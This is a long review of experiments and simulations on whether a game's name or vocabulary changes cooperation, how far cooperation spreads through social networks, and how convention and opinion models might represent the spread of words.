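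In a larger study, 537 people played two different games, a dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma, in either order. Those who had answered a moral question before the first game gave 36.8 per cent of their money in the second, compared with 30.9 per cent for those who had not. None of the four separate comparisons was significant, and the combined result was only just significant (p = .034).

Participants did not learn the result of the first game, so their partners' behaviour cannot explain the carry-over. But people who answered the question also gave more in the first game, and some may have given more in the second to be consistent. In that case, their earlier choice carried over rather than the question itself. The two games were also only a few minutes apart.

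Playing one game can influence behaviour in the next, even without suggestive words. *Games as frames* (Ockenfels and Schier, 2019) compared trust games with stag hunts, in which two players do best if both take a risk. In its stag hunt, each player got 11 if both chose X, but a player who chose X alone got 1. Choosing Y guaranteed 7. Because the players' interests agree, neither has a reason to fear exploitation, unlike in a trust game.

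Students in Cologne played five games of the same kind without learning the results, then guessed what percentage of people in an earlier experiment had chosen X in a stag hunt. Those who had played stag hunts guessed 81 per cent on average, and those who had moved first in trust games guessed 59 per cent. In a second study, other students predicted how people had behaved in five games of the same kind, then played a game themselves. In the stag hunt, 74 per cent of those who had made predictions about stag hunts chose X, compared with 45 per cent of those who had made predictions about trust games.

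These differences could be large enough to become permanent. In this stag hunt, a player who cares only about money should choose X if he thinks his partner is at least 60 per cent likely to do the same. If such players kept meeting people from their own group and expected the rate of X choices to match the last round's, the group that started at 74 per cent would all choose X from then on, and the group that started at 45 per cent would all choose Y.

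The carry-over also affected choices that did not depend on expectations. Second players in a trust game decide what to do if their partner trusts them, so they do not have to guess what their partner will do. Even so, 61 per cent repaid trust after thinking about stag hunts, compared with 37 per cent after thinking about trust games.

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand gave people much longer to get used to cooperating or defecting. At Harvard, 96 people played about 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each round had a seven in eight chance of being followed by another with the same partner. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 1 point, but could expect to lose 21 later if the partner stopped cooperating for good. In the other version, the chance was one in eight, and a defector gained 2 points but could expect to lose less than half a point later. As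 intended, most people learned to cooperate in the first version and to defect in the second.

Everyone then played several one-shot games. In the dictator game, people from the cooperative version gave away 22.7 per cent of their money and people from the other version gave 9.5 per cent. The difference appeared again online among 237 Americans, who gave 27.4 per cent after the cooperative version and 16.5 per cent after the other. The online recipients had not taken part in the first stage, so dictators had no reason to reward or punish them for what earlier partners had done.

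Peysakhovich and Rand believe that people make a habit of whatever usually benefits them and follow it without much thought when the situation changes. To test this, they gave participants three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The first stage affected later generosity among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but had no significant effect among the 31 who solved all three.

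The incentives created these habits, since the two moves were just called A and B. A name could create habits indirectly if it kept people cooperating for long enough, as "Community" may have done in Zurich. However, Bernold and colleagues let players donate some of their earnings to a carbon-offset project at the end of their sessions, and players' behaviour in the public goods game poorly predicted whether they gave. Their social value orientation, measured before either game, was a better predictor. The donations therefore give no sign that ten rounds of cooperation had become a habit.

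### After days or weeks

No experiment seems to have changed only the name of a game and then tested the same players again days or weeks later. All the studies of carry-over measured it within a single session.

Field experiments on taxpayers come closer to testing whether the effect lasts, because people usually read an appeal some time before they file a return. Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite three that found no effect of moral appeals on tax evasion. Any effect may have faded by the time people filed, but taxpayers may also distrust a moral argument from an authority that wants their money.

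Cooperation may become stable once a norm has formed. Møller and colleagues describe a long-term experiment by Aron Szekely and others that used a similar game about a shared risk. Norms strengthened over repeated rounds, and once they had settled, behaviour responded less to changes in the risk. But those norms formed because people risked a shared loss, and a game's name gives them no such reason to keep cooperating.

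A follow-up would need far more people than the original experiments. If about half of all players cooperate and the game's name changes the rate by 15 percentage points on the day, an experimenter needs about 175 people under each name to have a four in five chance of detecting the effect. If only 5 points of the effect were left a week later, the experimenter would need almost 1,600 under each name, and would have to start with more because some would not come back. A small follow-up that found nothing would be weak evidence that the effect had gone.

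The experimenter would also have to choose whom the players meet the second time. If they returned to the same group, they might cooperate because they remembered how its members had behaved rather than because of the game's name. Having them play an unnamed game with strangers would separate these two effects.

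## Whether cooperation and selfishness pass from person to person

A game's name directly affects only the people who read it. It can affect others indirectly if its readers pass on a behaviour, an expectation or a vocabulary.

Behaviour, expectations and vocabulary can all pass from person to person. Behaviour spreads when someone cooperates or defects because somebody else did. Expectations spread when someone comes to believe that others will defect, perhaps from a rumour, without having seen them do it. Vocabulary spreads when people call a partner an "opponent" because others do. Vocabulary and behaviour can spread separately. A trader may pick up his colleagues' talk of opponents and still share information with them, and a player who keeps meeting defectors may start defecting without picking up any new vocabulary. Experiments on networks have mostly measured behaviour.

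### Telling influence from resemblance

Friends can behave alike even if neither has influenced the other. Fowler and Christakis (2009), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, cite earlier work in which altruistic people tended to befriend other altruistic people. Suppose that half of a population cooperates in 80 per cent of games and the other half in 20 per cent, and that people make friends only within their own half. Even if nobody influences anybody, cooperation will look contagious, because the friends of someone who has just cooperated will cooperate 68 per cent of the time, and the friends of someone who has just defected 32 per cent.

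Shared surroundings can also make people behave alike, even if they don't influence each other. Two colleagues may both become less helpful because their firm started paying bonuses for individual sales. In the Zurich experiment on game names, everyone in a session read the same title, so players might have behaved alike because of the title or because they influenced each other.

Experimenters can rule out both explanations by pairing people at random within the same version of a game, so that whether someone meets a generous or a mean stranger depends on chance. If people who met generous strangers later give more to somebody else, the meeting is the likely cause.

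### How far influence travels

Fowler and Christakis reanalysed an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which 240 people played a public goods game in groups of four for six rounds. Each player received 20 points per round, and nobody played with the same person twice. After each round, players saw what each group member had contributed. In one version they could also pay to punish each other.

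Because the groups kept changing, Fowler and Christakis could trace chains of influence. If Ann meets Ben in round 1 and Ben meets Carol in round 2, Ann's contribution may affect what Ben gives in round 2, and that may affect what Carol gives in round 3. Carol has never met Ann or seen what she gave. The table shows how much more a player gave for each extra point contributed by one person earlier in the chain:

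| Distance between the players | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one round later | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Two steps, two rounds later | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Three steps, three rounds later | No effect found | 0.06 |

The effects of a single meeting also lasted for several rounds. Fowler and Christakis estimate that when a person gave one extra point in the first round of the game without punishment, others gave three more points in later rounds as a result, with 1.8 coming from the three other members of the group and 1.2 from nine people whom those three went on to meet. Giving one point less had the opposite effect, and average contributions in this version fell as the game went on.

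The evidence is good for one step and reasonable for two. If Ben gives 0.19 points more because of Ann, and Carol responds to Ben in the same way, Carol should give 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04 points, more. That is consistent with the estimate of 0.07, whose margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.10. But three steps at 0.18 each should produce an effect of only 0.006, which is a tenth of the reported 0.06 and well below the lower end of its margin of error. More than one chain connected some pairs of players, but too few to explain the difference. Random assignment also fully rules out other explanations only in the first round. After that, two players may give similar amounts because both have met people whom the same generous player influenced.

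Fowler and Christakis suggest that people mimic the behaviour they see. But conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give, would also give more after meeting generous people, because they would expect more from the next group. We therefore can't tell from contributions alone whether people copied the behaviour or changed their expectations.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested influence in networks that stayed the same. In each game, 24 people recruited through Mechanical Turk took positions in a network and played ten rounds with the same five neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six to a random web. In some games a computer secretly played four of the positions and contributed everything or nothing in every round. Suri and Watts ran 113 games, 40 of them to check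 their method. The other 73 were:

| Planted players | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | No significant difference between the networks |
| Four who gave everything, spread out | 13 | The other players gave more |
| Four who gave nothing, spread out | 17 | The other players gave less |
| Four who gave everything, in two adjacent pairs | 20 | Their neighbours gave more, but players two steps away gave slightly less |

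This is a cleaner test of direct influence because the human players could not affect the planted ones. The planted players seemed to influence only their neighbours. People next to two planted cooperators gave less than people next to one. Suri and Watts infer that many people want to contribute when others do, but that very generous neighbours tempt them to take advantage.

Suri and Watts present this as evidence against the idea that cooperation spreads three steps. They object that Fowler and Christakis measured distance in an unusual way. In a fixed network, a person two steps away is a neighbour's neighbour in every round. In the reshuffled groups, two steps also means two rounds, so the measure mixes distance between people with each person's tendency to keep behaving the same way.

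This limits what the reshuffled groups can show about friends or colleagues, who meet repeatedly, but it does not account for the two-step effect, since Ann and Carol are different people who never met. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because the expected effect is so small. Suppose that, out of a possible 10 points, a planted cooperator gives 6 more than the person he replaces. At 0.19 per step, his neighbour would give 1.1 points more and the neighbour's neighbour 0.2 points more. Contributions varied a lot from game to game, so a study of 20 games could easily miss an effect of that size. In a fixed network, the person in between also has other neighbours, who may influence him to give closer to what he gave before.

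The players in the 113 games came from a panel of 152 people, and some played as many as 40 times, so the games are not independent samples of people. Suri and Watts found that experienced players contributed about as much as new ones, which makes this less of a concern.

### When people can change partners

A player in a fixed network can respond to a selfish neighbour only by giving less. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand, Fowler, Christakis and colleagues, 2013) examined what happens when players can also leave. Groups of about 20 people played a game in which cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike. Neighbours stayed the same in the fixed network, while in the other two the experimenters picked 10 or 30 per cent of all pairs after each round and let one member of each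 pair make or break the link between them.

Jordan and colleagues measured how neighbours' choices in one round predicted whether a player switched in the next. Their regressions imply the changes in odds below. (The odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, so a rise in the chance from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies them by 2.25.)

| | Fixed | 10% of pairs | 30% of pairs |
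|---|---|---|---|
| Odds that a defector starts to cooperate, if all neighbours cooperated rather than none | × 2.2 | × 4.5 | × 4.4 |
| Odds that a cooperator starts to defect, if no neighbours cooperated rather than all | × 10 | × 38 | × 13 |

Neighbours' choices predicted a switch to defection much more strongly than a switch to cooperation. In the fastest-changing network, cooperative neighbours made no clear difference to whether defectors switched to cooperation until about the fifth round, when players were forming few new links. Jordan and colleagues suggest that, while links were still forming, defectors switched to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours did. Players who had just gained more new neighbours were indeed less influenced by their neighbours' choices. The fastest-changing network also sustained the most cooperation in later rounds, so a population can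 cooperate a great deal without cooperation being especially contagious.

Jordan and colleagues used no planted players, so a neighbour may cooperate in round 4 because the player cooperated in round 3. Some of the association may therefore come from the player influencing the neighbour, who then influences the player in return. This makes the size of the effects less certain than their direction.

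In three earlier experiments on fixed networks, defection spread but cooperation did not. Players saw their neighbours' earnings as well as their choices. Defectors usually earned more, which may have discouraged players from copying cooperative neighbours.

### Seeing what others choose and what they earn

Many computer models of cooperation assume that people copy whichever neighbour earned the most. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, tested this on 169 volunteers in a 13 by 13 grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours. The moves were labelled "blue" and "yellow" to avoid framing the choice. Cooperation began above 50 per cent and fell to about 20 per cent. More than 70 per cent of choices matched those of the best-earning neighbour, but many matches happen by chance when there are only two moves. The researchers found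 about as many matches when they shuffled players' positions in the data.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the test with 1,229 people. They placed 625 in a grid where everyone had 4 neighbours and 604 in an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16. Cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent in both networks. Players could see the difference between their neighbours' earnings and their own, but it did not predict what they did next.

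Players' choices depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and whether they had just cooperated themselves. In both experiments, people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. This was not true of people who had just defected, who if anything cooperated less when more neighbours cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern "moody" conditional cooperation. It would make cooperation easier to lose than to recover, because neighbours' cooperation has little effect on someone who has already stopped cooperating.

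A later experiment found that earnings do have some influence. For *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) put 144 people in grids of 16 and showed neighbours' earnings to 80 of them but not to the other 64. When a neighbour had earned 10 points more than the player, the odds that the player switched moves were about 30 per cent higher if earnings were hidden and 90 per cent higher if they were visible. The earlier experiments had shown earnings to everyone, so they lacked this comparison. But the result is less certain than it looks, because Grujić and Lenaerts treated every decision as a separate observation, although the players came from only nine groups whose members responded to each other. Total cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The moody pattern appeared in both, so seeing what others earn cannot be its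 only cause.

In *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, Fiala and Suetens (2017) combined 71 studies of public goods games, with 5,565 participants in groups that stayed together. Showing players what each member had contributed raised contributions by about 6 percentage points, while showing what each member had earned lowered them by about 12. They found a similar pattern in 18 studies of games in which a few firms compete, where showing each firm's profits made it harder for players to keep prices high together.

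Showing players one another's earnings made no difference in the first round, when they knew they would see the figures but had not yet seen them. This suggests that players changed their behaviour in response to the figures, for example by copying whoever had earned the most. Fiala and Suetens also mention that the figures may have led players to think more about money or to notice unequal outcomes.

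In a public goods game, anyone who can see all the contributions can work out all the earnings. Displaying the earnings as well therefore adds no information, but it draws attention to individual gain, much as individualist terminology does.

The estimated effect of displaying earnings is less certain than the number of studies suggests. Only about 13 of the 119 versions with usable data displayed each member's earnings, and the effect became significant only after Fiala and Suetens controlled for the return on each contributed point. They also compared separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Leaving out studies designed to test the effect of information hardly changed the result, so selective publication of such studies probably does not explain it.

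### How a minority can replace a name

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied how a word spreads through a group. They recruited 194 people for ten online groups, each with 20 to 30 members including planted players. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The planted players then all switched to a different name, such as "Mary", and kept using it.

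In the five groups where planted players made up less than 25 per cent, only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others had adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted player determined whether the new name caught on. The largest planted minority that failed was 21 per cent, so the tipping point in these groups lay between 21 and 25 per cent.

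Matching pays in this game, so it is a coordination game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma. The table compares what a player gains by switching in each, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points:

| Share of others who have already switched | Gain from switching to the new name | Gain from switching to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −16 cents | −1 point |
| 25% | −10 cents | −1 point |
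| 50% | 0 | −1 point |
| 75% | +10 cents | −1 point |
| 90% | +16 cents | −1 point |

A new name can take over once a quarter of the group uses it, even though switching benefits a person only when more than half do, because people see just a few of the others at a time. Centola and colleagues could predict about 80 per cent of choices by assuming that people use the name they have met most often in roughly their last 12 encounters. If 25 per cent of a group use the new name, about 1.4 per cent of the others will have met it at least 7 times in their last 12 encounters, compared with only 0.4 per cent if 20 per cent use it. Each person who switches makes the others more likely to meet the new name, and above the tipping point the change sustains itself.

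Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent figure is not universal, because people may be attached to an old convention or prefer the new one. According to the model in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a minority of less than 10 per cent would be enough to change the convention if the new name paid twice as much as the old one.

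In a prisoner's dilemma, conditional cooperators who feel bad about exploiting a partner do best by matching the partner's choice, as players do in the naming game. A committed minority of cooperators might therefore win them over, but it gives selfish players no reason to change. Cooperators can also be exploited, unlike someone who always types "Mary" in the naming game, so their presence may even tempt some conditional cooperators to take advantage. Having two generous neighbours seems to have had this effect in Suri and Watts's networks.

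The naming game is a better model for vocabulary, since people who talk to each other have a reason to use the same words. That reason is weaker for "opponent" and "co-player", because everyone understands both and a mismatch causes almost no problems. People who adopt the word "co-player" may also still defect. The names in the experiment did not suggest how to treat anyone, so their spread cannot show whether people who adopt a word also change their behaviour.

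None of these experiments gave different vocabularies to different members of a network. An experimenter could give individualist instructions to some players, chosen at random, and neutral instructions to the rest, then follow the players with neutral instructions. In Buchter and colleagues' first experiment, individualist wording lowered cooperation by 11.5 percentage points, equivalent to 2.3 points out of 20 in a public goods game. If people give 0.19 points less for each point by which a partner's contribution falls, somebody whose three partners had all read that wording would give about 1.3 points less in the next round. If individual contributions typically vary by about 7 points around the average, the experimenter would need about 450 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With only one such partner, each condition would need about 4,000 people.

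Such an experiment would still have to separate the spread of words from the spread of behaviour, because players who read individualist instructions would probably both defect more and talk differently. Experimenters could let these players send messages but hide their choices from the recipients. If the recipients then began to write about "opponents" and to defect more, any influence from those players would have come through the messages, since the recipients never saw them defect.

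## Computer models of spread through a network

Buchter and colleagues simulated a network of artificial players, or agents, with different vocabularies. They based the agents on the choices people had made in the researchers' first experiment, then had them play each other for thousands of rounds to see whether a modest effect on individuals could lead a whole population to cooperate or defect.

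### How the simulation works

The main network had 800 agents, each standing for a student at the Technical University of Denmark. The students had taken part in the Copenhagen Networks Study, which recorded their contacts through smartphones. Two agents were neighbours if the students were friends on Facebook. The simulation ran as follows:

1. A share of the agents, ρ_I, received a rule based on the choices of players who had read the individualist wording. The rest received a rule based on the collectivist wording. Every agent kept its rule throughout.
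2. In each round, agents played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours.
3. One agent in ten then reconsidered its move and compared itself with one neighbour, chosen at random. If both had made the same move, the agent kept it. If not, its rule gave it a certain chance of defecting.
4. This continued for 10,000 rounds.

The rule is a logistic function, which turns any score *s* into a probability:

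chance of defecting = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βs*))

An agent with a score of zero has a one-half chance of defecting, and higher scores make defection more likely. The number *β* measures how closely choices follow the score. The score starts from a bias, which depends on what the agent and its opponent did in the last round. Points that the agent or its neighbour earned by defecting raise the score, and points earned by cooperating lower it.

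Take an agent that has just cooperated with a cooperator and earned 1 point. It compares itself with a neighbour that defected against a cooperator and earned 1.25. For a collectivist agent, the bias is −0.11, each point from cooperating counts 0.21 and each point from defecting counts 0.23. The score is −0.11 − 0.21 + 0.23 × 1.25, or about −0.03. Multiplied by a *β* of 4.6, this gives a 46 per cent chance of defecting. The table compares the three rules, although the simulation used the neutral one only as a baseline:

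| | Collectivist | Neutral | Individualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias after mutual cooperation | −0.11 | 0 | 0.054 |
| *β* | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Chance of defecting, from the bias alone | 38% | 50% | 58% |
| Chance of defecting, counting the points too | 46% | 58% | 71% |

In Buchter's thesis, the table of weights shows the weights on points earned by cooperating without a minus sign. This report treats them as negative, so that they reduce the chance of defection. They must be negative, because otherwise cooperators would become more likely to defect the more they earned, and the simulated populations could not have reached the near-complete cooperation that she reports.

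### From cooperation to defection

The population soon settled on complete or almost complete cooperation when few agents used the individualist rule, and on complete defection when many did. With ρ_I around 0.3, the outcome was unstable and the population could end up either cooperating or defecting.

Buchter and colleagues also varied the temptation to defect, *t*, which is what a defector earns against a cooperator, from 1 to 2 points. As *t* rose, cooperation died out more often, but the increase was gradual. Raising ρ_I could take the population from one extreme to the other at any level of temptation. They conclude that terminology has a larger effect than financial incentives of the size experimenters usually offer.

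The two effects are about equally large in a single decision. For the collectivist agent above, raising *t* from 1 to 2 raises the chance of defecting from 40 to 66 per cent. Switching to the individualist rule at a temptation of 1.25 raises it from 46 to 71 per cent. Over a whole simulation ρ_I matters more, probably in part because the bias enters every decision, while *t* enters only when somebody has defected against a cooperator. The comparison also depends on the ranges tested, since a temptation of 5 points would presumably have had a larger effect.

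As cooperators became rarer, those who remained were more tightly clustered. The researchers measured this by comparing the number of links between cooperators with the number expected if the same cooperators were scattered at random. A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns nothing and repeatedly has reason to switch. Within a cluster, cooperators earn points from each other, and a cooperator that compares itself with another never switches.

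The pattern was similar in the three other networks that Buchter describes in detail. Cooperation survived most easily on a square grid, where each agent had four neighbours, and least easily in a network of students who had sent each other text messages. An artificial network with a few very well-connected agents gave much the same results as the Facebook network.

### What the tipping depends on

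The agents did not behave quite like the people in the experiment, because Buchter and colleagues changed both the game and the fitted rules:

| Change | Their reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| They used a milder dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 1 point instead of 2, and mutual defection pays 0 instead of 1. | It is standard in such simulations. In the original game, agents that respond only to points tend to end up defecting for good. | Cooperating with a defector costs nothing, since either move earns 0. |
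| They set the neutral biases to zero and kept the differences between the three rules. | The fitted rules leaned strongly towards defection, perhaps because the original game was harsher. | Before points count, a neutral agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. |
| They gave a neighbour's points the same weight as the agent's own. | The fitted weight was close to zero, which would leave neighbours with little influence. Other simulations use equal weights. | Agents respond to neighbours' earnings far more than the players did. |
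| They made agents keep a move they share with the neighbour. | Random switching broke up clusters and hid the effects of the network. | Once everybody makes the same move, nobody ever changes. |

Buchter acknowledges that the milder dilemma changes the players' incentives and is "worth worrying about", but sets the concern aside to follow the field's usual practice. She defends the last change with Bicchieri's account of norms, according to which a person who sees others following a norm has no reason to abandon it. The researchers had to add this rule after fitting the model because some of their players had broken it.

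The sharp division between full cooperation and full defection depends heavily on that rule. When everybody defects, everybody earns nothing, so only the biases count. Without the rule, a collectivist agent that reconsidered would have a 45 per cent chance of defecting, and an individualist one a 49 per cent chance. More than half would go back to cooperating, so full defection could not last.

A rough calculation estimates where such a population would settle instead if agents met at random, the temptation were 1.25, and all the other changes stayed in place. Without the rule, a population of collectivist agents settles at about 54 per cent cooperation and a population of individualist agents at about 37 per cent, whatever level they start from. The words still make a difference of 17 percentage points, but there is no tipping point. The calculation ignores clusters, which could change the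 figures, but the added rule was what kept clusters stable in the simulation.

The weight on neighbours' points is also crucial, because behaviour in this model spreads through neighbours' examples. The players in the experiment hardly responded to what they learned about another participant, and people in the network experiments responded more clearly to their neighbours' choices than to those neighbours' earnings. The simulation therefore works out the consequences of assuming strong influence, and is not evidence that people influence each other so strongly.

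Setting the neutral biases to zero raises another problem. Mutual cooperation always earned a player 2 points in the experiment, so a bias after mutual cooperation could not be distinguished from a response to those points. Buchter and colleagues shifted the biases but left the response to points unchanged, so their results depend on a division between the two that could not be determined from the data.

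Some of the published weights also differ from what the described changes should produce. The weight on an individualist agent's own points from defecting, multiplied by *β*, is about 0.92 in the fitted rule but 1.25 in the adjusted one. For a collectivist agent, it changes only from 1.09 to 1.06. With the fitted weights on points, the gap between the two vocabularies in the worked example would be 18 percentage points instead of 25.

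The simulation suggests that a difference between individuals of roughly the size seen in the experiment can decide what a whole population does, if people readily copy their neighbours and hold on to a move that their neighbours share. The value of 0.3 depends on where the researchers set the biases, so it is not an estimate of how many economists a society can tolerate.

### Agents that keep their vocabulary

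Only behaviour spreads in this simulation. An individualist agent whose neighbours are all collectivist will usually end up cooperating, but it still uses the individualist rule after 10,000 rounds. Buchter and colleagues also ran versions in which agents with the same rule were more likely to be neighbours, as people who talk alike often are, but these agents kept their rules too.

To represent the spread of words, the model would need a second process in which agents sometimes adopt a neighbour's vocabulary. Agents would also need a way to learn which words a neighbour uses, because at present they see only moves and points. Researchers would also have to find out whether a person who picks up "opponent" from a friend comes to play like a person who learned it from an experimenter's instructions, with a definition and practice questions.

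### Sorting situations in the same way

The simulated agents always know which game they are playing. In *What Situation Is This?*, Gibbons, LiCalzi and Warglien (2021) modelled people who do not know this, because they sort many different games into a few familiar types. In their model, a "frame" is a shared way of sorting games, so it covers many games rather than describing one.

Gibbons, LiCalzi and Warglien start from the idea that a prisoner's dilemma mixes common interest with conflict. An earlier version of their paper (2017) gives an example. In a game of common interest, both players get 10 if both cooperate, 6 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. In a game of pure conflict, a defector takes 6 from a cooperator, and otherwise nobody gains or loses. If each game is equally likely, the average payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma: 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection,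 6 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If the chance of the common-interest game is above 60 per cent, cooperating pays better whatever the other player does.

In the 2021 model, every game has two features, the reward for cooperating and the prominence of the common interest, each measured from 0 to 1. If they add up to more than 1, cooperating is better for each player, and if they add up to less, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But people notice only whether each feature is above or below some threshold, and they treat all games that look the same as if they were the average game of that type.

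They cooperate when both features look high and defect when both look low. When one looks high and the other low, their choice depends on the threshold. If it is above one half, even a "low" feature can be fairly large, so the average game of this type favours cooperation. If it is below one half, the average game favours defection. The formulas that Gibbons and colleagues give imply these average payoffs:

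| Threshold for "high" | When the two features differ | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Defect | 0.21 |
| 0.49 | Defect | 0.04 |
| 0.51 | Cooperate | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | Cooperate | −0.08 |
| None: people see every game exactly | – | 0.17 |

Coarse sorting can therefore leave both players better or worse off than perfect knowledge would. A pair with a threshold of 0.51 cooperates in many prisoner's dilemmas that it mistakes for games of common interest, and both players gain. A pair with a threshold of 0.49 defects in many games where cooperating would have been better for both players. The pairs behave very differently even though their thresholds are almost the same. Neither pair knows that it is sorting games, so if the second saw the first cooperate in what looked like a prisoner's dilemma, it would not understand why cooperating worked.

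Suppose a leader wants to change how people sort games. In the model, people remember examples of low and high cases and set the threshold halfway between the two averages. If the low examples average 0.25 and the high ones 0.70, the threshold is 0.475, so people defect when a game's two features differ. If they remember only four high examples, a striking story with a value of 1 raises the high average to 0.76 and the threshold to 0.505, and they switch to cooperating. If they remember nineteen, the same story raises the threshold only to about 0.483. They keep defecting and end up slightly worse off, because fewer games now look high on both features.

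A label like "Community Game" might work in a similar way, by making an ambiguous situation look like a familiar one. But the model is a theory about two people and has not been fitted to data. Gibbons and colleagues leave language to future work. Modelling the spread of words would require a larger group, a separate threshold for each person, and a rule for how hearing a word changes that threshold.

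A first step is to let two people with different thresholds talk. After a mismatch, they agree to tell each other truthfully what they see before acting, and then choose using the combined information. If their thresholds lie on either side of one half, the threshold closer to one half determines whether the pair leans towards cooperating or defecting. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, they cooperate unless at least three of their four judgements are "low". But they exchange only judgements, and neither adopts the other's way of sorting.

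### When opinions change along with behaviour

In the simulation of Danish students, agents see what others do but have no opinion of it. Davidson, Zino and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas*, give every player in a public goods game both a move and an opinion. The opinion runs from 0, full support for defecting, to 1, full support for cooperating. Players hear the opinions of their neighbours in a network, and care about three things: money, agreeing with their neighbours, and acting in line with their own opinion. The weights on these, *α*, *β* and *λ*, add up to 1. (This *β* has nothing to do with the one in the logistic rule.) If players have no fixed prejudices, a player cooperates when

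*α*(*r*/*n* − 1) + [*βλ*/(*β* + *λ*)] × (*ȳ* − ½) > 0

Here *n* is the number of players, *r* is the pot's multiplier, and *ȳ* is the average opinion the player hears. The first term is the money lost by contributing, and the second is the influence of other people's opinions.

With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a contributor loses 0.6 of each point. If money has a weight of 0.1 and the other two concerns 0.45 each, a player cooperates only if the average opinion is above about 0.77. His new opinion is halfway between that average and his move. If everybody starts at 0.8, everybody cooperates, and opinions rise to 0.9 and then 0.95. If everybody starts at 0.7, everybody defects, and opinions fall to 0.35 and then 0.175. If money has a weight above about 0.17 and the other two concerns still count equally, nobody ever cooperates, however strongly the others support it.

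Davidson and colleagues' model is closer to the spread of words because people influence each other through the opinions they express. A player's moves affect others only indirectly, by changing the opinions that player goes on to share. But the model doesn't include words, and to add them, Davidson and colleagues would have to specify how hearing a term changes a person's opinion or the weight that person puts on money.

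What people say can also differ from what they do. In *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025) let 100 simulated players choose a move and say which move is right. Players gain from the game itself, from agreeing with others, and from doing what they say is right. They tend to copy whoever does better, and in some versions they copy that player's priorities as well as behaviour.

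In the prisoner's dilemma, a population can settle into a stable state where everybody says cooperation is right but defects. This happens when people care about matching what others say but not about acting on what they say themselves. Because cooperating costs money and people can voice approval for free, approval spreads to everyone without making anybody cooperate. When people care instead about matching what others do, the population can split into two groups that express the same belief but act in opposite ways.

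Zimmaro and colleagues' model has no network, since everyone plays everyone else. It would also need more than two statements to represent a vocabulary, and a way for a word to change behaviour other than through a wish to be consistent. It does not separate empirical from normative expectations, a distinction Bicchieri's definition requires. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions*, a 2025 paper, models the two separately, along with each person's own moral standard, and lets all three change over time.

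### Letting the words themselves spread

*Evolutionary ecology of words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025) describes a model in which words spread between agents. Each agent carries a word or short phrase as it moves around. When two agents meet, a large language model judges which word wins, and the loser adopts the winner's word. In the first trials, the words were animal names and the stronger species won, so the words had no bearing on cooperation. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have used evolutionary game theory to study cooperation and language separately. They propose models in which people talk before they choose, so that each can change how the other sees the decision.

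A simple addition to the simulation of Danish students shows how much the results would depend on the way people adopt words. Suppose each agent talks to one other randomly chosen agent per round. A collectivist agent that talks to an individualist one adopts the individualist vocabulary 6 per cent of the time, and an individualist agent that talks to a collectivist one switches 5 per cent of the time. This one-point difference would raise the individualist share from 10 to 30 per cent in about 135 rounds. The share would keep rising, and cooperation could then collapse even though nobody's incentives had changed.

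If agents instead adopted whichever vocabulary they had heard most often in their last dozen conversations, as people did in the naming game with faces, a share of 10 per cent would almost certainly shrink. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, a 2026 paper, similarly examines whether norms spread from a single contact, like a disease, or only when several people reinforce them. An experimenter could test which is true of "opponent" and "co-player" by varying how many users of the word each player chats with.
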